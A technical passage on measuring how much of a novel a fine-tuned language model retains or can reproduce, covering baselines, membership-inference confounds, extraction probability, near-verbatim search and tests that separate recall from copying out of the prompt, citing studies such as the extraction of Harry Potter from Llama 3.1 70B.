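(−0.60 − (−2.70)) − (−2.40 − (−2.80)) = 2.10 − 0.40 = 1.70

Economists call this a difference in differences. It is the best fallback when a second fine-tuning is impossible, because it needs only one fine-tuned model, the original model and a comparable second book. The two answers agree here because general adaptation contributes 0.40 on both novels. If training on novel A helped less with novel B than with other chapters in the style of novel A, the calculation would subtract too little and overstate the retention.

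### Telling the books apart without a model

The problem with comparing different books is clearest in research on membership inference, the task of inferring from a model's behaviour whether a text was in its training data. Researchers usually evaluate membership inference tests by AUC, the probability that a random training text scores higher than a random text from outside the training data. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1.

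One widely used dataset, BookMIA, takes its training texts from books that GPT-3 is known to have memorised, and its other texts from books first published in 2023 or later. The best published test for telling the two apart reached an AUC of 0.88. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, reached 0.914 with a program that only counted words and never used GPT-3. The program still reached 0.803 when the excerpts used to build it and those used to test it had no authors in common, so recognising particular authors and their characters cannot explain all of its success. Das and colleagues did the same with seven other datasets and beat the best published result each time. A high score on such a dataset is therefore not evidence of memorisation, although these results do not show that GPT-3 had failed to memorise the books.

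Matching books by publication date can still leave detectable differences between the groups. One dataset compared books that Project Gutenberg had added before February 2019 with books it added later, all originally published between 1850 and 1910. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, could separate the two groups almost perfectly by counting words, largely because Project Gutenberg had changed the standard text at the beginning and end of its files. After they removed the first and last tenth of every book, the AUC was still 0.89. The words that distinguished the groups included the old spelling "mediæval" and a racial slur. Das and colleagues found that the web links also differed, because the file extension had changed from .htm to .html.

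Topics can also change quickly. Das and colleagues compared scientific papers from February and March 2023, before and after the cutoff of one training set. The March papers were about 25 times more likely to contain either "GPT-4", which OpenAI released that month, or "iccvfinalcopy", a term connected with the ICCV conference, whose submission deadline was also in March.

Random assignment removes these clues. When Meeus and colleagues applied their word counter to a training set and a test set that the developers had split at random, its AUC was between 0.48 and 0.55 on all seven types of text. Published membership tests also did not do significantly better than chance on such randomised data. Filtering the test set after the split can bring the clues back. Removing every test document that overlapped substantially with the training data left an unusual selection of documents, and the word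 counter's AUC rose as high as 0.86. Discarding held-out chapters because they share too many phrases with the training chapters risks the same distortion.

Newer test collections are designed to include matching from the start. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes a copy of a model from partway through its training and compares documents it had already trained on with documents due later in the same run, since both come from the same source. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) matches its two groups on text quality, period and wording, and includes an unmatched version so that researchers can measure how much a test relies on differences in these features.

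A classifier that uses only word counts is quick to build, so anyone comparing two sets of passages can run this check first. If it can distinguish trained chapters from held-out chapters, the model's scores may differ because the chapters use different words. The classifier can always distinguish two novels by the names in them alone, but this doesn't affect the matched gain, which compares two models on the same text.

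### Inserting passages at random

A researcher who controls the training can choose at random which passages to include. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) did this in *Hubble*, training pairs of models from scratch with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. The standard model in each pair trained on ordinary web text. The perturbed model trained on the same text plus inserted texts, including short passages from popular and unpopular Project Gutenberg books. They randomly assigned each text a number of copies, usually 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256.

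This gives two baselines. The standard model shows how well a model predicts a passage without the insertion, and the passages assigned zero copies show how well the perturbed model predicts the same kind of text when it hasn't been inserted. If both comparisons give the same result, it is unlikely to be due to a difference between the models or between the passages. Varying the number of copies also shows how much repetition a model needs to memorise a passage.

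The copy counts are accurate only if the original web text does not already contain the passages. For Hubble, Wei and colleagues removed 7,540 documents that matched the material they planned to insert. The insertions made up only 0.08% of the smaller training set, and they found no loss of general ability in the models trained with them. They also found that passages repeated the same number of times were memorised more strongly when the training set was smaller. This is a reason to expect a model to retain more of a novel when it is fine-tuned on that novel alone than when the novel is part of its pretraining data, although they did not test fine-tuning.

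*Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) controls the wording even more tightly by varying the number of copies of a fixed sentence, so any change in the loss can't come from one sentence being easier than another.

A tester with a single manuscript can use the same method. If novel A has forty chapters, the tester could randomly choose ten to leave out of the training data, ten to include once, ten to include four times and ten to include sixteen times. The fine-tuned model's scores on the four groups would show how retention grows with repetition, with the ten omitted chapters as the baseline. With only ten chapters in each group, a few unusually easy ones could distort the result, so the tester should subtract the original model's score on each chapter from the fine-tuned model's score before comparing the groups.

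### Completing text that was not in the training data

Even a word-for-word completion needs a baseline if it is short. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model from scratch and collected about 150,000 sequences of 50 tokens that it could complete exactly when given the first 25. They deleted every exact occurrence of these sequences from the training data and trained a new model on the rest. The new model still completed up to 40% of the sequences.

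The sequences survived mostly because the training data still contained close copies of them. The researchers searched the data for a random sample of the surviving sequences and found near-duplicates of every one, just different enough to escape deletion. When they instead deleted any stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with a target sequence, the survivors fell to about 1%. Many of these were patterns that a model can continue without having memorised them, such as counting in Roman numerals. *Train Once, Answer All* repeated the design with a small OLMo 2 model, and many of the sequences that the original model could complete were software licences and other boilerplate.

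A reference model is valid only if its training text contains no version of the passage. If novel B reuses an early draft, a magazine extract or a chapter of novel A, model B will learn part of novel A and the matched gain will be too small. These experiments found no case of a model composing someone's original prose by chance. If model A continues a distinctive page of novel A exactly and model B cannot, near-copies and simple patterns are not a plausible explanation.

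Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, offer a way of filtering out commonplace text without training a reference model at all. They split a sequence into an opening p and a continuation s, and count it as memorised only if it meets two conditions:

P(s | p) > m and P(s | p) / P(s) > n

The first condition requires the model to be likely to produce the continuation after its real opening. The second requires the continuation to be much more likely after that opening than in general. To estimate P(s), the researchers average the continuation's probability after many other openings drawn at random from the training data. In their example, the model may give "John Doe" a high probability after "The murder was committed by" only because John Doe is a common placeholder name. If so, the name will also be fairly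 probable after many other openings and will fail the second condition.

Tiwari and colleagues compared this ratio with counterfactual memorisation on 50 sequences from Wikipedia text, training small models with and without each sequence, and found a correlation of 0.71. When they applied their test to larger models from the Llama and OPT families, 55% to 90% of the sequences that earlier methods had counted as memorised failed the test. Fifty sequences are too few to settle how well the ratio can replace retraining, and the researchers describe the Wikipedia experiment as a proof of concept.

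The metric has limited use for a novel. A sentence about named characters is improbable after almost any random opening, so nearly every distinctive passage will meet the second condition. Some predictable text will meet it too. The numerals V, VI, VII are unlikely in general but very likely after I, II, III, IV, so they would count as memorised even though the model is only continuing a sequence. The metric also uses only one model, so it cannot show when that model learned the passage. A little-known psalm quoted in novel A could meet both conditions, but it would also meet them in the untouched model and in model B, so its matched gain would be close to zero.

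## Measuring how much of a passage is retained

In the invented experiment, model A gives the tokens of novel A about 5.5 times the probability that model B gives them. That is good evidence of retention, but it doesn't show whether anyone could extract the novel's sentences from model A. To find out, the tester has to look at what the model is likely to write when given the words that come before individual passages.

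### Log-probability and rank

The most sensitive measure is a passage's log-probability. The tester splits the passage into an opening and a target, gives the model the opening, and adds up the log-probabilities of the target's tokens. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) measures memorisation this way. At the averages in the experiment, a 50-token target from novel A scores −115 under model B and −30 under model A. The target is far more likely under model A, but model A would still almost never write it, because e⁻³⁰ is about one in ten trillion.

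A log-probability means little without a comparison, since predictable text scores high under any model. One solution is to rank the true text among decoys that differ from it in a single detail. Suppose novel A contains the sentence "The keeper's daughter sold the boat to a man named Orrin." The tester makes 1,023 copies, each with another name in place of Orrin, and sorts all 1,024 sentences by log-probability. Exposure expresses the result in bits:

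exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the true text)

If the sentence with Orrin ranks first among the 1,024 candidates, its exposure is 10 bits, the maximum. If it ranks 256th, its exposure is 2 bits, and it would rank at least that high by chance a quarter of the time. High exposure is evidence that the model retained the name, even if it would rarely write it. For example, after "sold the boat to", the model may strongly prefer "her cousin" to any man's name.

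Decoys are easy to make for a name or a phone number but much harder for a paragraph. If the decoy paragraphs are clumsier than the novelist's, the original will rank first whether or not the model has seen it. The tester can check by ranking the same candidates with the untouched model and with model B. If the original ranks first there too, the decoys are no use.

### Exact continuations and extraction probability

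A stricter test checks whether the model, given the opening, outputs the exact target under greedy decoding. It needs no access to probabilities, and a 50-token match is easy to explain to a court. But Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, point out that it gives only a yes or no from a single query. Most people use chat models with sampling, so the model may still regularly output a passage that fails the greedy test.

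*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from *The Great Gatsby*. Given the opening of a passage, one Llama model assigned a probability of 0.148 to its greedy continuation, which differed slightly from the book, and 0.143 to the book's exact text. The greedy test finds no exact match here, although about one sample in seven would reproduce the passage exactly.

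Extraction probability is the chance that one sampled continuation reproduces the target exactly. It equals the product of the probabilities of the target's tokens, so small differences in token probability have a very large effect over 50 tokens. The table shows this effect for targets whose tokens all have the same probability.

| Probability of each token | Extraction probability of 50 tokens | Chance of at least one exact copy in 100 samples |
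|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.36 | Almost certain |
| 0.95 | 0.08 | Almost certain |
| 0.90 | 0.005 | 40% |
| 0.87 | 0.001 | 9% |
| 0.55 (model A's average on novel A) | 10⁻¹³ | About one in 100 billion |

The last column comes from the formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the extraction probability and n is the number of samples. At a probability of 0.90 per token, a tester who draws 100 samples will miss the passage about 60% of the time. A tester who can read the token probabilities doesn't need to sample.

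The result also depends on the length of the target. If the model assigns each correct token a probability of 0.98, the probability of extracting the whole target is 0.36 for 50 tokens and 0.13 for 100, so two tests are comparable only if their targets are equally long.

### How an average hides recitation

The tester now draws 400 separate passages of 100 tokens at random from novel A, gives both models the first 50 tokens of each, and calculates the extraction probability of the other 50. The results are invented, like the rest of the experiment.

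| Novel A | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability per token | −0.60 | −2.30 |
| Probability of a 50-token target at that average | 10⁻¹³ | 10⁻⁵⁰ |
| Passages with an extraction probability of 0.01 or more | 24 of 400 | 0 of 400 |

A model can average −0.60 per token and still recite some passages. A target must average −0.092 per token or better to have an extraction probability of 0.01, and a typical passage scores far lower. But 24 passages out of 400 hardly affect the average. If model A were certain of every token in all 24, the other 376 would only have to average −0.64 to bring the overall figure to −0.60. A model that scored −0.60 on every passage would have the same average, and nobody could extract anything from it. Testers should therefore report how many passages are above a given extraction probability, as well as the average.

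A sample of 400 can miss a few extractable passages, so the zero for model B needs an upper bound. If a share q of the passages in novel A were extractable from model B, a random sample of 400 would contain none of them with probability (1 − q)⁴⁰⁰. This probability falls to 5% when q is 0.75%, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the share is below 0.75%. That is at most ten of the roughly 1,330 passages of this length in a 100,000-word novel. The 95% confidence interval for model A is about 4% to 9%, so sampling error can't explain the difference between the models.

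This bound applies only if the tester chose the passages at random. If all four hundred came from the first few chapters, we would learn little about the last ones. The bound is also limited to this copy of model B and to 50-token openings. A longer opening might make more of the text extractable.

### Results for 200 books

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, used extraction probability to measure how much of 200 books each of 14 models had memorised. They tested models that continue text rather than chat models, but the method also works on an instruction-tuned model after fine-tuning on running text, if the tester gives it the opening without a chat request. It has five steps:

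1. Take 100 tokens from the book and split them into a 50-token opening and a 50-token target.
2. Run the model once over all 100 tokens. A single pass gives the probability of every target token after the true text before it, so the model doesn't have to generate anything.
3. Adjust these probabilities to match the way people would sample from the model. Cooper and colleagues allowed only the 40 most probable tokens at each step, set the rest to zero and rescaled the 40 so that they add up to 1.
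4. Multiply the 50 adjusted probabilities, and count the target as extracted if the product is at least 0.001.
5. Move ten characters forward in the book and repeat.

*The Great Gatsby* has about 271,000 characters, which gives around 27,000 overlapping targets. The windows overlap this much because a model may reproduce a sentence from one starting point but not from another a few words away. Coverage is the share of the book's characters that lie inside at least one extracted target.

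The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles. Cooper and colleagues picked half of the test books at random and chose the rest to include bestsellers, obscure books and works by authors who were suing Meta. Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books. Llama 3.1 70B memorised the most, but even its coverage was below 2% for most titles. Its coverage of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* was about 96%. The table compares that book with *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the plaintiffs, at two stricter thresholds.

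| Model | *Harry Potter*, probability of at least 0.01 | *Harry Potter*, at least 0.5 | *Sandman Slim*, at least 0.01 | *Sandman Slim*, at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.38% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.27% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.08% | 0.34% | 0.26% |

All three models had trained on Books3, so how much of a book a model memorises depends on more than whether the book was in its training data. Models of similar size can also memorise very different amounts. Llama 3.1 70B had a coverage of 49.1% on *The Alchemist*, compared with 3.9% for DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter model and 5.8% for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B, although it is not public whether those two trained on Books3.

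Averages hid this spread, as they hide the 24 passages in the invented experiment. Only about 0.6% of sequences drawn at random from the whole of Books3 were extractable from Llama 3.1 70B, yet Cooper and colleagues found that the same model had memorised almost all of *1984*. A developer could truthfully report the 0.6%, but George Orwell's publisher could not learn from it how much of the novel the model had memorised.

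Coverage also depends on how much of the book the tester puts in the prompt. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* was about 12.5% with 50-token openings and nearly 80% with 800-token openings. A low score with short openings is therefore weak evidence that the model has not memorised the text. Both models in a matched comparison need openings of the same length.

### How high a probability counts as evidence

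The threshold of 0.001 is strict, because it requires the target's tokens to have a geometric mean probability of at least 0.87. Cooper and colleagues checked it on books published after Llama 3.1's training data ended. In one of these, *Great Big Beautiful Life*, the only targets with a probability of 10⁻¹⁵ or higher came from the copyright notice and some popular quotations. They also tested Phi 4, a Microsoft model that had not been trained on whole copyrighted books, on *We Were Eight Years in Power* by Ta-Nehisi Coates. The only extractable passages were famous quotations, including verses from the King James Bible and part of a speech by Barack Obama.

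Short targets need a much higher threshold. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues ran the greedy test with OLMo 2 32B on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from articles dated after the data ended. The model completed 7.5% of the ten-token targets from its training data and about 1.8% of those from the later articles, so we would expect roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions from predictable text alone. With 50-token targets, it completed 0.74% of the passages from its training data and only one from the later articles, which turned out to have a copy in the training data.

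They also describe how to set the threshold from unseen text instead of choosing it in advance. The tester scores N unseen passages of the same kind and calculates

p = (1 + number of unseen passages that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

for each passage under test. A small p means that unseen text rarely scores so high. This is close to ranking a sentence among decoys, except that the comparison passages are real text. If the tester used 400 passages from novel B as the unseen text for model A, the smallest possible p would be 1/401, or about 0.25%. That is a low false-positive rate for one passage. But in a test of 400 passages that the model had never seen, about one would reach it by chance.

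For whole books, Cooper and colleagues matched each title in Llama 3.1's training data with a later book by the same author. They removed quotations from the later book and used its highest passage score as the threshold. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the thresholds were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹, far below 0.001. Because they are only the highest scores observed, they don't guarantee any particular false-positive rate. At the threshold for *The Da Vinci Code*, 68.5% of the book counted as memorised, but only 12.3% would come out word for word within 100,000 attempts at each passage.

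Most of that book is therefore stored in the model but could not be extracted by sampling. If a passage has a probability of 10⁻²¹, sampling a thousand times a second would take nearly seven times the age of the universe to reach a 95% chance of producing it once. Cooper and colleagues propose using the term "extractable memorisation" only for passages that exceed the matched threshold and that the model would also produce within a realistic number of attempts.

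Most of novel A is in the same position. A typical target has a probability of 10⁻¹³ under model A and 10⁻⁵⁰ under model B, which is overwhelming evidence that model A retained the text, but model A has almost no chance of outputting it. If we count a few hundred attempts as realistic, only the 24 passages are both retained and likely to be output. At a probability of 0.01, about 300 samples give a 95% chance of at least one exact copy.

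### Near-verbatim matches

Exact matching treats a passage with one altered comma as a complete failure. Near-copies can be counted by drawing many samples, but Cooper and colleagues estimate that reliably measuring a probability of 0.001 this way would take about 100,000 samples per passage. Adding up the probabilities of all the near-copies is infeasible because, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than a trillion sequences differ from a 50-token target in at most two places.

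Their method, k-CBS, finds the most probable continuations and checks which are close to the target. It extends the opening with each of the 40 most probable next tokens and keeps the 20 most probable results. It then extends each of those in 40 ways, keeps the best 20 again, and repeats this until the continuations are 50 tokens long. The last extension produces 800 continuations, each with its exact probability. The tester adds up the probabilities of those within five edits of the target, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one token. This takes about as much compute as drawing 20 samples.

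The total is a lower bound because the search may have dropped some near-copies. The search usually works well for memorised text, because a continuation that reaches the threshold of 0.001 can depart from the model's most probable token at most nine times in 50 tokens. Any token that is not the most probable one has a probability of at most 0.5, and ten factors of 0.5 bring the product below 0.001.

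On 10,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B, the four ways of counting gave these results:

| Test | Exact copies only | Up to five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probability of at least 0.001 | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The most complete test found more than four times as many passages as the exact greedy test. Rates on unseen Wikipedia text stayed close to zero, so coincidental matches from allowing five edits do not explain the increase.

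For Llama 2 70B and *The Great Gatsby*, k-CBS found 1,606 passages that had failed the exact test. Of these, 1,289 had an exact probability of zero. This can happen when a single token of the target is not among the 40 most probable, even if the model would get every other token right. Many of the differences between the near-copies and the target were trivial, such as a space after a dash. In one such case, counting near-copies raised the probability from below 0.001 to at least 0.777.

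The gain from counting near-matches may be smaller for a model fine-tuned on a manuscript, because the tester has the exact file it trained on, whereas *The Great Gatsby* exists online in many editions. Five edits can also change a passage's meaning, since even one can turn "Orrin" into another name or remove a "not". The tester should read a sample of the near-matches and report how many edits they contain.

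### Coverage from sampled text

k-CBS and extraction probability both require access to the model's token probabilities. With many commercial models, the tester has only the text they write. Liu and colleagues therefore calculated the coverage scores in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* from sampled text, and the method is quite different from the one used for the 200 books, although both produce a percentage of a book.

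The measure compares the 100 outputs written from each excerpt's summary with the entire book, ignoring the book's punctuation, and marks every run of at least five matching words. It then removes any part of a match that shares five consecutive words with the prompt, and keeps what is left only if it is still at least five words long. The score pools the remaining marked words from all outputs for all excerpts.

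Excluding matched words that also appear in the prompt can make the score too high or too low. In an example Cooper made up, the book has "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh", and the summary in the prompt mentions Frodo, his companion Sam and a decision to "go down to the marsh". If the model outputs the book's exact eight words, they all count, because the prompt never has five of them in a row. The score can be too low if a model recites 13 words and the summary happens to contain the middle five. The four words left on each side are too few to count, so the whole match is excluded.

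Pooling is a bigger problem, because a hundred outputs per excerpt add up to about a hundred times as much text as the book. If a model writes an ordinary five-word phrase in 1% of its outputs for an excerpt, the phrase has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100 outputs, and one appearance counts as much as a hundred. Cooper also notes that a single match marks every place where the phrase occurs in the book, so a five-word phrase that the author uses six times adds 30 words to the score.

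Cooper also complained that nobody could tell how much of the coverage came from short matches. Liu and colleagues now provide a breakdown that assigns each covered word to the longest match containing it.

| Books tested after fine-tuning on | Average coverage | From runs of 5–9 words | 10–19 words | 20–49 words | 50 words or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murakami's novels | 48.54% | 76.6% | 11.7% | 6.1% | 5.6% |
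| The same author's other books | 35.24% | 89.8% | 6.7% | 1.8% | 1.7% |

Liu and colleagues cite the 5.6% as evidence that the coverage does not come from short, generic matches. For most books, the table supports the opposite conclusion, since at least three-quarters of the covered words are in runs of fewer than ten words. The exceptions include GPT-4o's outputs for *Coraline*, where runs of 50 words or more cover 68.9% of the book, which chance matches could not explain.

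Researchers usually count a match as extraction only if it is at least 50 tokens long, or about 37 words. A tester with a large set of outputs can calculate coverage for both the fine-tuned model and the reference model at several minimum match lengths, such as 5, 20 and 40 words. If the fine-tuned model scores higher at five words but not at 20 or 40, it may only have picked up the author's phrases and names. A higher score at 40 words would be strong evidence of retention.

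### The longest run

The longest run of matching words is the easiest result to understand, but there are two ways to calculate it. Liu and colleagues report both the longest match within a single output and the longest unbroken block of covered words after pooling the outputs. A pooled block can be much longer than the match in any single output. If one output matches words 1 to 7 of a page and another matches words 6 to 12, the block is 12 words long, although neither output matches more than seven. Only the single-output match shows what a user might see. Liu and colleagues' version of that match may include words from the prompt, so the tester should check for those separately.

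The longest match can only grow as the tester draws more outputs, so a fair comparison needs the same number of outputs from each model. It also describes only one passage, perhaps the most quoted in the book. A model may reproduce one famous page and nothing else, which gives a long match but coverage close to zero. Conversely, Cooper found that in 24 of 243 combinations of book and model, coverage was between 20% and 51% but no output matched more than 20 consecutive words of the excerpt it was based on.

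The most complete reproduction so far is of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Cooper and colleagues prompted Llama 3.1 70B with only "Mr. and Mrs. D" and had it continue 50 tokens at a time, using a search similar to k-CBS. They fed its output back in as the prompt, and their program supplied the next chapter heading whenever the model would have stopped. This produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity of 0.992 on a scale where 1 is identical. Most of the differences were in spacing, capital letters and spelling, such as "Mom" for "Mum".

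## Separating recall from the weights from copying out of the prompt

Llama 3.1 70B produced a copy of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from a prompt of a few words. The prompt was too short to supply the book's text, so the model recalled the text from its weights. Lemley and Cooper describe the book's next token as far more probable at each step than any plausible alternative. Most tests put more text in the prompt, and that text may let a model produce a passage it has not retained.

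In the invented experiment, the tester puts the full text of each of the 400 passages from novel A in a prompt and asks each model to repeat it. Model A and model B both reproduce all 400. Model B was never trained on novel A, so reproducing a passage that is in the prompt is not evidence that a model has memorised it.

### How a prompt can supply the answer

Language models can copy text from the prompt even if it never appeared in their training data. Much of this copying depends on small components of the network called induction heads. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) explains how they work. If token a was followed by token b earlier in the prompt, and a appears again, an induction head attends to the earlier b and raises the probability that b comes next. Researchers look for these heads by giving a model the same random sequence of tokens twice. The model has not memorised the sequence,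 so it can predict the second copy only from the first.

In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found other heads that copy whole words by meaning. Models also use these heads to translate words. When the researchers disabled the token-level heads, the models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have copied exactly. A close paraphrase of something in the prompt is therefore no better evidence of retention than an exact copy.

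Sometimes the prompt contains only part of the answer. If a character in novel A sings the same verse in several chapters, an opening that includes the verse once will help the model produce it the next time. Longer openings make this more likely. A summary can also include some of the book's phrases. Even an unusual name or a two-word phrase can make the right sentence easier to produce, and these are too short for the coverage score in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* to exclude.

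The opening of a passage can also make the rest predictable without containing it. After Liu and colleagues deleted sequences from the training data, models still completed some of them, including predictable ones such as a list of American presidents with their terms of office. A model needs facts from its weights to continue that list, but it could have learned them from thousands of other texts.

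In all these cases, the tester can give model B the same prompt. If model B also produces the passage, training on novel A is not needed to explain the result.

### A ladder of cues

The tester tries the same passages with weaker and stronger cues to find out how much help model A needs to reproduce them. The invented results below are for the 24 passages that model A can reproduce from an opening. A passage counts as returned if its 50-token target appears in at least 1% of outputs.

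| Cue in the prompt | Passages that model A returns | What success shows |
|---|---|---|
| Title of the novel | 0 of 24 | The weights supplied the whole passage. |
| Summary of the passage | 2 of 24 | The weights supplied the wording that the summary lacks. |
| First 50 tokens | 24 of 24 | The weights supplied the continuation, provided that it was not predictable from the opening. |
| Full passage | 24 of 24 | The model can copy. |

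Model B returns neither of the two passages when given the same summaries, so their wording must have come from model A's weights. The other 22 appear in the output only when the prompt contains the words just before them. Someone with a copy of the novel could extract all 24, but someone who knew only the plot would probably get very few.

The zero for the title is weak evidence, because a title doesn't indicate which of the novel's roughly 1,330 passages to write. Even if model A recited a randomly chosen passage on every attempt, any particular passage would appear only about once in 1,330 outputs. Giving the chapter and scene as well would make the test fairer.

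A chat model may also refuse, and a refusal, like an empty output, is not evidence that the model has lost the text. *DE-COP* (2024) gives the example of a user who claims to have forgotten the first page of *Gone with the Wind* and asks for the opening paragraphs. In October 2023 the assistant supplied the novel's first sentences. In January 2024 it responded to the same request by apologising and offering to summarise the book.

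A model can have facts stored in its weights and still fail to recall them when given a particular kind of prompt. Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*, trained a two-layer model on synthetic text about 256 subjects, each with eight attributes. The model could supply the attributes in text like its training data, but it scored close to zero when the prompt was a bare list, the equivalent of "Niagara Falls, Canada. Colosseum, Italy. Parthenon," with the next country missing. After the researchers fine-tuned it on such lists for half of the subjects, it could also complete lists about the other half. Those subjects were not in the fine-tuning lists, so the model must have stored their attributes earlier.

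Memorisation probes can also give false alarms. *ANIMASK* (2026) used a similar range of cues to check that six models had not memorised the stories in its tests. In one probe, the model had to give the ending from the title and a synopsis. In another, it had to continue a 60-word opening with the exact words of the text. Some probes raised flags, but none of the flags turned out to reflect memory of the text. The causes included easily guessed names and scene headings that recur throughout a script.

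### Filling in a missing name

Another type of cue is almost the whole passage, with one character's name hidden. *Speak, Memory* (2023), a study of which books ChatGPT and GPT-4 had memorised, popularised this test, called name cloze. *OWL* (2025) uses passages that contain exactly one character name, so the rest of the passage can't reveal it. A correct answer suggests that the model has memorised the passage, because names are usually hard to predict from context.

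This reasoning is weaker for a model fine-tuned on a single novel. *Speak, Memory* found that when ChatGPT and GPT-4 got a name wrong, they were more likely to give one from a book they had memorised than from a book they hadn't. Model A might similarly give the main character's name for almost any passage. If that name were the right answer in 40% of the test passages, model A could score 40% without recalling any of them. The tester should compare its score with that from always giving the most common name, or test only minor characters.

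### Changing a name in the supplied passage

Testers can also alter a passage before putting it in the prompt. Suppose the tester replaces Orrin with Halvard in the scene where the keeper's daughter sells the boat, then asks who bought the boat. If model A answers "Orrin", the name must have come from its weights, because the prompt no longer contains it. If model A answers "Halvard", it used the prompt, but it may also have retained the original name.

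Model B should answer "Halvard" almost every time. *Shaping the Document, Not the Model* (2026) found that models with no earlier information about a subject adopted a passage's claims about it at or near the maximum rate.

Without the alteration, both sources give the same answer, so the score can't distinguish them. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) tested a fine-tuned model on questions that supplied names together with descriptions, and it got 86.4% right. It still got 83.8% right without the descriptions, and 85.3% when letters replaced the names, so either the names or the descriptions were nearly enough by themselves. When the researchers moved the names onto the wrong descriptions, the model followed the name in 58.8% of cases and the description in 33.1%. Before fine-tuning, it had followed the name in 52.7%. Fine-tuning had raised ordinary accuracy by about 17 points but had barely changed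 which one the model followed.

Other training data may have a larger effect on whether a model recalls text from its weights or copies it from the prompt. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) cites earlier work in which fine-tuning a model on answers it could already give made it rely more on its weights and less on the prompt. The tester should therefore give the altered passages to the untouched model as well as to models A and B.

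The new name has to replace the old one everywhere, including in possessives and nicknames, but automatic replacement can produce nonsense. In *Faithfulness-QA* (2026), changing "Chicago" to "Amritsar" created a baseball team called the Amritsar White Sox. *WHODUNIT* (2025) renamed characters in detective novels after Harry Potter characters and Hollywood celebrities, whose names bring their own associations. *Beyond Math* (2024) describes using placeholders such as P0, names from another culture or names from the same culture. An ordinary name from the same culture is probably best for this test, because it changes the passage least.

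The question also has to match the altered passage, so if the tester renames the keeper's daughter in the scene, the question has to use her new name too. In an early version of one control, *Shaping the Document* asked about one entity but supplied a passage about another, and three models followed the passage in 68%, 36% and 34% of cases. When the question and passage matched, the rates rose to 90%, 74% and 59%.

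Changing one name tests something different from changing all of them. *MemoReason* (2026) replaced varying proportions of the names in documents with fictitious ones and tested three models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. Replacing every name reduced accuracy on reasoning questions, but accuracy partly recovered as the share of replaced names rose beyond half, presumably because fewer familiar names remained to conflict with the altered text. That conflict is useful for detecting retention, so changing one name is the better test for it. Changing every name is more useful for testing comprehension, because it makes the book harder to recognise.

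Cooper and colleagues came across a natural version of the altered-text test when they generated the nearly complete copy of *Harry Potter*. One line in the first chapter differed from their reference text and at first looked invented, but it matched editions printed before 2004. Later editions changed the line, so the model had reproduced real text from an edition the researchers were not using.

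### When copying overrides recall

If model A answers "Halvard", that is only weak evidence that it has not retained "Orrin". Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026) found in *To Copy or Not to Copy* that a single sentence in the prompt could keep models from stating facts they knew. They used questions from two datasets, PopQA and EntityQuestions, and kept only those for which a model could both recall the true answer and copy a false one from the prompt. A false sentence might place Elkhorn Ridge, which is in Antarctica, in the Americas "according to records". With such a sentence in the prompt, the models almost never gave the true answer.

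The researchers then tried to change the models' choice by adjusting their internal activations. For 27 types of fact, they compared the activations when a false answer appeared in an irrelevant sentence with those when it appeared in a sentence that answered the question. The average difference is a vector v, which they added to the activations h at chosen tokens and layers:

h′ = h + αv

A positive α pushes the model towards recall and a negative α towards copying. Farahani and colleagues used α = 30 to restore recall with sentences that stated the false answer directly. They used α = −3 to induce copying with vague sentences such as "Official logs include the Dublin entry", which the models would normally ignore. The table gives the highest success rates at any layer on PopQA.

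| Model | Recall restored, question first | Recall restored, context first | Copying induced, question first | Copying induced, context first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 66% | 54% | 34% | 3% |
| T5Gemma, 2 billion | 74% | 70% | 46% | 21% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | 25% | 52% | 15% | 8% |

Farahani and colleagues conclude that copying is easier to induce than recall, although the success rates are higher for recall in every row of their table. They call copying easier because it needed an intervention only a tenth as strong, worked from several positions in the prompt and did little harm to fluency. Restoring recall worked only at the tokens of the false answer and sharply raised the perplexity of the output. The success rates for copying and recall are hard to compare because they come from different kinds of sentence.

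Their prompt instructed the models to copy the answer from the context if it was there, so the preference for copying came partly from that instruction. The models were also small. Still, the result shows that a model can have memorised a fact and still give the false answer in its prompt. An altered-text test is more likely to reveal retention if the prompt doesn't instruct the model to answer from the passage.

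### Open-book and closed-book versions of one task

Removing the source from the prompt rules out copying. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues built two tasks that they could test with the source (open-book) and without it (closed-book).

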